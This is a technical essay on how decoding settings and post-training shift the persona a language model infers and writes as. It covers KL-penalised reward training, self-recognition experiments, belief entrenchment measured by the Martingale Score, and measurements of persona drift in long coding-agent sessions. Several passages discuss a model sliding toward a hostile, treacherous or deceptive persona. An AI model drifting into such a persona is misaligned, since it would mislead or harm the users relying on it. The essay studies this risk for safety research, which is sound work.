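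The risk is therefore greatest when a model writes at length on one subject, with little text in its context besides its own and a decoder that keeps favouring the same persona. Long stories and unattended reasoning fit this description better than a conversation in which the user often changes the subject.

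## Models trained on sampled text

The calculations so far treat the predictive distribution as a forecast of what an author will write next, which fits a base model. But developers train most deployed models further, rewarding some replies over others, and models now also learn from text that other models wrote. After such training, a probability of 20% may not be a forecast about any author, and exact sampling conserves a different set of beliefs.

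### A reweighting built into the network

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if reward were the only aim of reinforcement learning, the best model would produce the single highest-scoring text every time. This would happen even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *p*₀ is the original distribution over complete texts, *p* the new one and *R*(*y*) the reward for text *y*, training maximises

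average of *R* under *p* − *β* × KL(*p*‖*p*₀)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The quantity that training maximises equals a constant minus *β* times the KL divergence from *p* to this solution, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

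The factor e^(*R*/*β*)/*Z* reweights texts, as the decoders' ratios do. Each persona's new weight is its old weight times the factor's average over the texts that persona would write. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as an update to a distribution over personas, and in this case the formula gives that update exactly.

In the earlier example, the hostile persona has a weight of 0.2 and one opening, while the polite persona has ten openings. Suppose a polite reply earns a reward of 1 and a hostile one earns 0.

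| Training | Chance of a hostile reply at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 38% |
| Strong penalty, *β* = 2 | 13% | 19% |
| Weak penalty, *β* = 0.5 | 3.3% | 1.1% |

With the weak penalty, training makes the hostile opening less probable than each polite one, so a low temperature now suppresses the hostile persona instead of promoting it. A developer who knows how temperature affects a base model can't assume it has the same effect after training.

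A decoder could produce the same mix of replies as the trained network without any training, by sampling from the original network and keeping every polite reply but only 13.5% of the hostile ones. Hostile replies would then make up 3.3% of those kept. But the original network would still start by assigning the hostile persona a 20% probability, and that probability would fall to 3.3% on average as it processed the reply. The trained network starts at 3.3% and stays there on average at temperature 1, which samples exactly from its new distribution, not the original one. The same reweighting therefore causes drift when a decoder applies it, but not when training has built it into the network's predictions.

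The formula applies to complete texts. For a single token, it implies that the new probability is proportional to the old one times the average of e^(*R*/*β*) over everything the original model might write afterwards. A token can therefore gain probability because of the text that may follow it, which is the main difference between predicting text and acting. If replies that begin "Let me check" tend to earn high rewards, the trained model may open that way often, even though people seldom do. Its probability for those words combines how common they were in human text with how well they worked in training, and the probability alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

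Real training only approximates this solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. The conservation proof holds for any *p*, so it doesn't depend on the formula. But it applies to the personas implied by the trained model's predictions, and those personas may no longer resemble the authors in the original corpus.

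### Sharpening the same text twice

A model trained on text that a decoder has altered also learns the decoder's changes. Suppose someone samples a large corpus at a temperature of 0.7 from a model with next-token distribution *p*, then trains a new model until it matches the corpus's distribution exactly. The new model's next-token distribution is then proportional to *p*^(1/0.7), so its text is sharpened even when sampled at a temperature of 1.

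If a user now sets the temperature to 0.7, the decoder raises the probabilities to the power 1/0.7 a second time. The effective temperature relative to the original *p* is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Repeating this process gives the following results for the untrained model with the hostile opening.

| Times sharpened at 0.7 | Effective temperature | Chance of the hostile opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
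| 1 | 0.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 59% |

Conservation holds for each model in the chain at its own temperature of 1, so a test at that setting would find no drift in any of them. The change occurs from one model to the next, as in the theorem by Marchi and colleagues on repeated retraining.

If a model exactly learned the distribution of text sampled at temperature 0.7, sampling from it at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, would recover the original distribution. In practice, the corpus usually mixes human text with text from several decoders, and no single temperature undoes the mixture. Truncation is harder to reverse. If top-p removed every text by some persona from the corpus, a higher temperature could not selectively restore that persona, because it would raise the probability of all unlikely tokens, including nonsense.

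### When the text looks sampled

A commenter in an online discussion of simulator theory argued that a model may detect the decoder's influence. In this account, a base model has no built-in information that it is producing the text, or at what temperature. But its training data include chatbot output, so any text could possibly have been sampled by a machine. As a decoder adds tokens, the model's predictions may shift from text typical of a particular human author towards text typical of a particular sampling process.

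Some hypotheses in the model's mixture then describe a persona together with a decoder. Suppose there is a common and a rare word at every step. A human writer uses the common word 75% of the time. A machine writer, whose text in the corpus came from a low-temperature decoder, uses it 90% of the time and starts with a weight of 1%. If the new text is also decoded at a temperature of 0.5, the common word appears about 90% of the time at first, and each token adds about 0.07 nats on average to the log-odds of the machine writer. As the machine writer gains weight, the common word becomes even more likely, which speeds up the shift, and the odds are about even after roughly 50 tokens. Under exact sampling, the expected weight of the machine writer would stay at 1%.

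The traces that decoding leaves in text are therefore evidence about the persona, regardless of what the text says. If most of the sampled text in the corpus came from AI assistants, a sailor's diary sampled at a low temperature would raise the probability the model assigns to an assistant being the writer. The diary might then start to sound like an assistant, even though nothing in the story calls for it. The strength of this effect depends on how much sampled text the corpus contained and how well the network distinguishes it from human text.

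A model that recognises the decoder's effect can also correct a mistaken belief about the persona. In the earlier example of a loyal and a treacherous persona, top-p removed every defection, and after 100 ordinary tokens the model's belief in the loyal persona had risen from 50% to 88%. Suppose the model also thinks there is a 50% chance, whichever persona is writing, that a decoder has cut off the defecting token. A treacherous persona then has a 57% chance of producing 100 ordinary tokens, because the cutoff would guarantee them, and the model's belief in the loyal persona rises only to 64%. If the model were certain about the cutoff, its belief would stay at 50%, because both personas would be equally likely to produce ordinary tokens.

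### How tuned models respond to their own text

G. and Lindsey looked for signs that post-trained models treat their own text differently from other text. The median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. But web text differs from chat replies in many ways besides its author, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the model recognises its own writing.

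In a second experiment, five instruction-tuned models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each model then processed all the answers, including its own. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest, because then all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

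The gap depends on size and training. It was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those of about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed no such gap, although the "own" answers it processed came from the tuned version. Tests on OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, avoid this problem because each checkpoint processed text that it had generated itself:

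- The base model showed essentially no gap.
- After training on example replies, the gap appeared only when the text was formatted as the assistant's turn. In other formats, the model's own text had higher entropy than other models' text.
- After training on pairs of better and worse replies, the gap appeared in every format.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it further.

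The first two kinds of tuning don't require a model to train on its own output, so such training isn't necessary for the effect. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant turns makes the model more confident in those turns. Its replies would then contain fewer surprising tokens, which would lower the entropy of later predictions. This would produce the gap without the model inferring who wrote the text. They don't settle on a mechanism.

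Personas affect the gap too. When the researchers told one model to play various characters, its entropy was lower when it processed text as the same character it had written it as. Entropy was lowest when the model did both as the default Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written one-sentence summaries of news articles. For its own summaries, the model gave the answer "Me" a probability of 85% to 88% at temperatures up to 1, but this probability fell sharply at temperatures of 2.5 and above. It was close to zero for human writing and for famous texts the model had memorised. Memorised text has very low entropy, so the model can't be relying on predictability alone.

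These results give little support to the idea that the model detects the exact decoder, at least from a single sentence. Its confidence that it had written a summary was about the same for all sampling temperatures up to 1. Its confidence was also similar for summaries by the base model, so it seems to recognise a kind of author rather than a particular network.

In a larger test, the same model judged summaries written by 22 characters while playing each character and the default Assistant. As the Assistant, it tended to disown a character's text if that text was harder to predict for the Assistant than for the character. For distinctive characters such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of the model's judgments was how much easier the text was to predict for that character than for the Assistant. G. also tried each of the other characters in place of the Assistant in this calculation.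 The Assistant ranked among the three best comparisons for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

One explanation, which G. calls speculative, is that the model uses Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses about whether the current character or the Assistant wrote the text. A separate test is consistent with this. Over the first 20 tokens, replies in the voice of a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant were two to three times as surprising under a generic assistant prompt as under the matching character prompt. The gap had narrowed by token 80. This would happen if the model gradually inferred that the character was writing, but the network could also have adapted to the vocabulary without inferring a character. All of this evidence comes from one model, and most of it comes from single sentences.

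### Asking a model for its temperature

If decoding settings leave traces in text, a model might be able to report its own settings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

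They regard such answers as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affects the sentence, which in turn affects the report. They present these answers as examples and did not measure how often the model was right.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could tell if their own sampling temperature was high or low. The temperatures ranged from 0 to 2, and the prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or a sentence with neither description. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. In a test that used only low and high temperatures, accuracy was no better than chance, and no model judged its own sentences better than other models did.

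Song and colleagues therefore argue that inferring the temperature from the text shouldn't count as introspection, since anyone who reads the text could do the same. The models also confused the decoder with the author, which matters more for the persona question. When the user had asked for a wild sentence, they still attributed it to a high temperature. The opposite mistake, attributing the effects of temperature to the author, drives persona drift. But a model's stated judgment of one sentence is a weak test of what it infers implicitly over a long text. In the calculation with the human and machine writers, one sentence would hardly have changed the odds.

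### When most tokens are nearly certain

Tuned models have low entropy, which limits how much temperature can change the choice of most tokens. If there are two possible tokens and the entropy is 0.02 nats, the likelier one has a probability of about 99.7%. A temperature of 0.7 raises this only to 99.97%. Over 500 such tokens, the expected number of unlikely choices falls from 1.5 to about 0.1. Lowering the temperature this way can move an expected persona belief by at most 0.3 percentage points per token. If the likelier token had a probability of 75%, the same temperature could move the belief by nearly 8 points.

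High temperatures can have a larger effect. At *T* = 2, the unlikely token's probability rises from 0.3% to about 5%, or about 26 unlikely tokens in 500.

A few uncertain tokens can determine the persona even when the rest are nearly certain. Suppose the first token of a 200-token reply decides whether the model refuses a request, and the probability of refusal is 75%. Once that choice is made, each of the other 199 tokens is 99.7% certain. The first token raises the average entropy only from 0.020 to 0.023 nats and leaves the median unchanged. Yet a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of refusal from 75% to 90%, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. The most uncertain tokens are therefore a better guide than the average to whether temperature matters. Guo and colleagues similarly found that whole-text sharpening acts mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens.

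Training can also fix a model's choice before it generates the first token. G. and Lindsey gave base and tuned versions of Llama eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each request at a temperature of 1. For every request, the tuned version concentrated on fewer topics than the base version. When they started the tuned model's reply with words about a different topic, its later predictions were less certain than when the same words followed a request for that topic. This suggests that the model's internal state already favoured a topic before it replied. If post-training fixes the choice of persona in the same way, lowering the temperature will hardly change the persona.

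### The settings providers now document

Several providers no longer let users change decoding settings, at least for their newer models. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message from GPT-5 mini, which accepts only the default temperature of 1. A user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is switched off. According to OpenAI's guide to the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, that model's reasoning can't be switched off, so if the same rule applies, its users can't change the temperature either.

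Anthropic has restricted temperature and top-p in stages. Its *Release Notes* (2025) told users of Claude Opus 4.1 to set one or the other, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both settings, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if they include these settings.

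Reward training may explain why providers, including Google in its advice on Gemini 3, prefer a temperature of 1. The objective averages the reward over texts drawn from *p* itself, so the trained model best balances reward and penalty at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature, users get text from a distribution that the training did not optimise. This doesn't explain DeepSeek's advice to vary the temperature by task, and providers may also have commercial or technical reasons for removing the controls.

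A provider may still alter the distribution at a temperature of 1, for example by watermarking the text. Anthropic's 2026 notes mention a text watermark on three models, which may be missing from Claude Sonnet 4.6's text if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Many watermarks bias the decoder's choice of tokens so that a detector can later find the pattern, and the link to sampling settings suggests that this one may too. Some watermarking schemes preserve each token's average probability and so cause no drift on average, while others favour certain tokens. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can avoid this uncertainty, since they choose the decoder and can read the full predictive distribution at every step.

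## What has been measured

The conservation proof covers beliefs computed by Bayes' rule from the model's own probabilities. Researchers can't observe such a belief directly in a real model, so they measure something else, such as the model's answer to a question at several points in a text. That answer can drift even under exact sampling, so drift alone doesn't show that the decoder caused it.

Suppose a model answers the same two-choice question twice. The first time, it gives answer A a probability of 70%. The second time, it gives A a probability of 40% if it chose A the first time and 80% if it chose B. Under exact sampling, the average probability of A falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52%.

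Conservation still holds here. Before the first answer, the model gave the second answer a 52% probability of being A. The first answer moves that figure to 40% or 80%, but the average stays at 52%. The fall from 70% to 52% compares predictions about two different answers. The same fall at a temperature of 0.7 would not be evidence about temperature without a measurement under exact sampling.

### Drift without an altered decoder

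Falck and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2024, on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three synthetic tasks whose data came from a simple, known source, so they could compare each model with a correct Bayesian calculation. They then let each model extend the data and checked whether its average prediction for the next item changed. The average stayed constant over short extensions but drifted over longer ones.

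One possible cause is that these networks receive each token's position along with the token. A network can therefore treat the fiftieth item in a list differently from the first, even when the order carries no information.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found different timing in *From Drift to Coherence*, which tested ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answer the same question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with its earlier answers still in view. At each step they read the probability of every option from the network's scores, then averaged these probabilities over many sequences. The averages drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off.

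Kim and colleagues compare this early period to the warm-up phase of some statistical simulations. They tentatively suggest that the list of past answers shows the model how uncertain it is, with identical answers suggesting confidence and mixed answers suggesting doubt. In their account, the list is long enough to steady the next prediction after several answers. When they started the list with five answers drawn independently by asking the question in the usual way, most of the drift disappeared.

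The seed answers also affected accuracy. For the repeated answers, the table scores the model's average answer over long sequences.

| Test | Asked once | Repeated answers | Repeated answers after five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

Without seeds, the model settled on a worse set of answers than the one it started with, so a belief that has stopped changing isn't necessarily the original one. The instructions may have contributed, because they showed the required format with a sample list of mixed letters. Kim and colleagues report that the models took only the format from this sample, but asking for a list may still produce more variety than asking for one answer.

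They also computed a summary measure of drift for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on 50 questions from the three tests. They picked each list of earlier answers from the five most likely lists. This is a form of truncation, so the figures don't describe exact sampling alone. Fine-tuning the models to make their early predictions match their later ones reduced the drift substantially. The models' confidence didn't always become more accurate, which is unsurprising because consistent predictions can still be wrong.

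Both studies compared prompts, training or lengths of text, so we can't infer from them what a different decoder would have done. But they show that researchers can't use changing answers to measure decoder drift unless they also run exact sampling on the same prompts.

### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property of Bayesian beliefs for another purpose. It tests whether models that reason at length respond to evidence or just become more convinced of their first opinion, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

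A second model, such as GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates the belief it expresses, from 0 to 1, at the beginning and at the end. Across many questions, He and colleagues then fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian reasoner it should be zero, because the initial belief shouldn't predict the direction of the change. Suppose a model starts at 80% on half its questions and 20% on the other half, and ends at 83% and 17% on average. The initial beliefs differ by 60 points and the average changes (+3 and −3) differ by 6 points, so *M* is 6/60, or 0.1.

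He and colleagues applied this measure to forecasting questions, opinions from a debate forum and acceptance decisions on scientific papers. They varied the model, the system prompt and the style of reasoning, including debates between two copies of a model. Entrenchment was common throughout. On questions with a known outcome, higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts.

Random errors in the ratings probably don't explain the positive scores. If the rater overstates an initial belief by chance, the belief will seem to fall afterwards, which pushes *M* below zero.

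A persona test would need a different statistic, because *M* can miss drift that a decoder causes. For example, if a low temperature raised the belief in a formal author by 10 points in every text, the initial belief would not predict the change, and *M* would be zero. The score also measures opinions that the text states openly, whereas a persona belief is a weight implicit in the next-token probabilities. He and colleagues did not include the decoder among the factors they compared.

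### Reading text in character

G.'s test provides the evidence closest to a persona belief. A model with a generic assistant prompt was given replies by three characters, such as a pirate captain, to the same question about what they think of when they look at the stars. The model predicted the text better as it got further into the replies.

The curve shows surprise averaged over all tokens from the first onwards, so an early gap still affects the average long after it has closed. If the first ten tokens were each 3 nats more surprising under the assistant prompt and later tokens were no more surprising, the average gap at token 50 would still be 0.6 nats. The model may therefore have adapted much faster than the curve suggests.

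G. didn't vary the decoder here. Belief in the true author should rise even without decoder drift, so the result is not evidence of drift. The experiment does suggest that a model can adjust to a new voice within a few dozen tokens, which is a precondition for the decoder's choices to matter.

### Persona drift in long coding sessions

For *CONTEXTECHO*, the largest study of changing personas, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors. The sessions came from coding agents, which read files, run programs and edit code for hours. At various points the researchers copied the session's context, told the model to set the task aside, and asked a personal question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the session.

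When asked for its favorite programming language in a fresh chat, an assistant usually replies that it has no preferences, but far into a coding session the same model might name Python. Another model scored each reply from 0 (not at all in the assistant's usual manner) to 3 (fully in it). The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text minus the score after an equally long piece of the real session.

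Ding and colleagues ran one session through 23 models from ten organisations. The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. Among the 22 models they measured at all twelve points, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. The gap was close to zero on arithmetic and geography questions, so the session hadn't just made the models worse at answering.

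The change usually came early. These are the gaps for four Claude models near the start of the session, where a step is one message from the user's side or the assistant's:

| Steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

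Across all 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly over time. Extracts from unrelated sessions, and shuffled extracts from the same session, had about the same effect as the real history, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the particular events. This fits the mixture view, in which a page of informal technical work is evidence about who is speaking. However, Ding and colleagues claim only a change of manner and take no position on an underlying persona.

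The study couldn't have detected a small decoder bias that builds up over thousands of tokens, because nearly all the models were reading a transcript that users, tools and a Claude model had written. The pattern doesn't look like the effect of such a bias, but this doesn't rule one out. Ding and colleagues state that they have not tested how the 23 models drift on their own output.

They didn't compare decoders either. They report only one temperature, 1.0, for the open model Qwen3-32B. That model had an average gap of 0.47 and a positive gap in every session, so the gap didn't require a low temperature.

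The size of the effect depends on which model judges it. Over the whole collection, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges from different model families gave averages from −0.116 to +0.166, and the combined score from a Claude judge and a GPT judge was indistinguishable from zero. The judges all scored Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026 tests using only the main judge, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

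A short reminder could reverse the change. In tests on Sonnet 5, inserting about 78 tokens that restated the assistant's role and gave an example of a terse reply raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Similar insertions that didn't mention the role raised it to about 2. Because so few words in the context can change the score this much, a comparison of decoders has to keep the prompts identical.

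### Experiments that changed the decoder

Several studies have varied temperature or top-p and measured something related to persona. Most found little effect on assistant models, but few tested for the kind of drift expected from the arithmetic.

*RealBehavior* (2023) found that temperature had a minimal influence on early GPT models' scores on personality questionnaires. But an average score can stay the same even when the distribution of answers changes. For example, if a model chooses 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to 17%, 67% and 17%, while the average stays at 3.

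*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared the spread of survey answers from two models made to answer as members of demographic groups: Phi-3, which was given persona prompts, and OpinionGPT, which was aligned with such groups. At low temperatures, both gave nearly the same answer every time to some questions. Higher temperatures largely fixed this but produced more invalid answers, especially from OpinionGPT. Phi-3's answers remained too uniform even then.

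*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared the choices of simulated people with those of real ones. The simulated choices differed significantly from the real ones in 41% of tasks with temperature set to 0.2 and in 38% with top-p set to 0.2, but neither setting had a statistically significant effect on this share (*p* = 0.87 and 0.63). Simulating a single persona instead of the study's broader "mega-persona" raised the share to 91%, so the prompt mattered far more than the sampling settings.

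These questionnaires and choice tasks are also too short to test whether the effects of temperature compound. Temperature changes which option the decoder picks, but a model that writes only a few tokens has little altered text to condition on.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo on story writing at every combination of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature had an appreciable effect on only one version, the one trained on example replies. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered a score for how similar that version's stories were to one another from 99.2 to 76.9.

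Temperature would cause some of that fall in any text, since sharper predictions lead to more similar stories. The score doesn't show whether the apparent author changed. The other versions responded weakly, which fits the low entropy of heavily trained models, since temperature changes low-entropy predictions very little.

*SaGE* (2024) measured how consistently models answer moral questions. Higher temperatures made answers to an identical question less consistent, but had almost no effect on consistency between rewordings of a question. Rewording may already cause so much variation that temperature adds little. A consistency score can't show which moral view becomes more common when the answers change. Larsen's tests of refusals also found less consistent behaviour at higher temperatures.

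*Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (2025) varied the temperature of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 0 to 1.6, but only for agents without an assigned personality. This can show how random the agents' decisions become, but not whether temperature weakens an assigned personality.

G. and Lindsey's entropy experiment comes closest to the mechanism, but it measured predictability rather than persona.

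### An experiment that would isolate the decoder

None of these studies combines long texts, several decoders and a measure of persona that exact sampling is known to conserve. A fairly simple experiment with an open-weight model could combine all three, because the researcher can choose the decoder and see every probability.

An experiment to measure this would start with prompts that leave the author's identity open, such as the beginning of a diary by someone who could be British or American. Each text would run to 2,000 tokens. An altered decoder would generate the first 50, 200 or 1,000, and exact sampling would generate the rest. A program would then count British and American spellings in the last 500 tokens, which always come from exact sampling, and classify each text as British or American.

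Because the model writes the endings with exact sampling, the share of British endings estimates its average belief in a British author at the moment of the switch. This estimate requires only one continuation of each text and no inspection of the network's internals.

A control group uses exact sampling from the first token. If 50% of its texts have British endings, compared with 58% of texts that switch to exact sampling after 200 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, the decoder has raised the average probability of a British ending by 8 percentage points. The definition of the ending must stay the same for every switching point, or the experiment would compare predictions about different things.

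With shares near 50%, about 1,600 texts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual level of significance. Twenty texts per group would give the same chance only for a difference of about 44 points. Ding and colleagues had this problem with small samples at one point in their main session, where DeepSeek V3's gap was −1.00 with one reply to each of five questions and +0.44 with 25 replies to each. Testing four altered decoders at three switching points each, plus a control, would take 13 groups of 1,600 texts, or roughly 42 million tokens in total.

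An experiment could compare a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.95, a frequency penalty, and greedy decoding. Greedy decoding would require many different prompts, because the same prompt always produces the same opening. Running the experiment on both the base and assistant versions of a model would show how much post-training reduces the effect of these settings on persona drift.

The *p*/*q* weights provide a check on the software. For temperature and the frequency penalty, which leave every token possible, the weighted share of British endings should match the control. The check works only for short openings. If the average squared weight is 1.25 per token, as in the two-letter example, 1,000 texts with 20 altered tokens give only about as much information as 12 exact samples. The weights aren't valid for top-p and greedy choice.

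The experiment would measure the size and direction of the drift in a real model. It could also test whether small biases compound. The drift formula predicts the direction at the first token from *r* and the belief after each likely token. The later switching points would show whether the drift continues that way, stops or reverses. The experiment wouldn't test conservation, which holds for these piles by the rules of probability.

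### Weak points of the design

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the persona. Spelling is easy to count, but it is weak evidence about an author, and a diarist may just be quoting a British friend. A decoder could also change what the text is about. If a low temperature led to more texts set in London than in Chicago, more would end in British spelling, and whether the author or the plot had changed would be a matter of interpretation.

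A judge has to identify the personas that people worry about, such as a hostile or deceptive one, and Ding and colleagues' five judges disagreed on whether the average gap was positive. Even unbiased judging errors shrink the measured difference. A judge who classifies 90% of each type correctly would measure a true difference of 5 points as 4. A judge who reacts to blandness or repetition could be less accurate, because the altered opening may affect the style of the ending, and the control group wouldn't correct for this.

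Another method takes less compute: copy the text at the switch, ask the model whether the author is British or American, and read the probabilities of the two replies from *p*. Sampling the replies with an altered decoder would distort the measurement. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that a top-p close to 0 makes almost any model look consistent, and recommends a top-p of 1. Here the temperature must also be 1. But exact sampling needn't conserve the answer to a direct question, and a model may describe an author differently from how it would continue the text.

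A measurement inside the network isn't necessarily better either. Ding and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-32B's internal activity to bring it back towards a direction that other researchers had associated with the assistant persona. The internal measure recovered, but the judged behaviour moved slightly the other way. Researchers would need to check an internal measure against finished texts before using it to compare decoders.

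Some texts will also end before 2,000 tokens. Preventing this would change the decoder again, so these texts should count as a third group, whose size might depend on the decoder.

Switching to exact sampling shows which persona the model has inferred, but it doesn't reproduce what users see, because a deployed system keeps the same decoder to the end. Adding a group for each decoder with no switch would show the decoder's full effect on the text, but the endings in that group would reflect both the inferred persona and the decoder's direct influence on the words.
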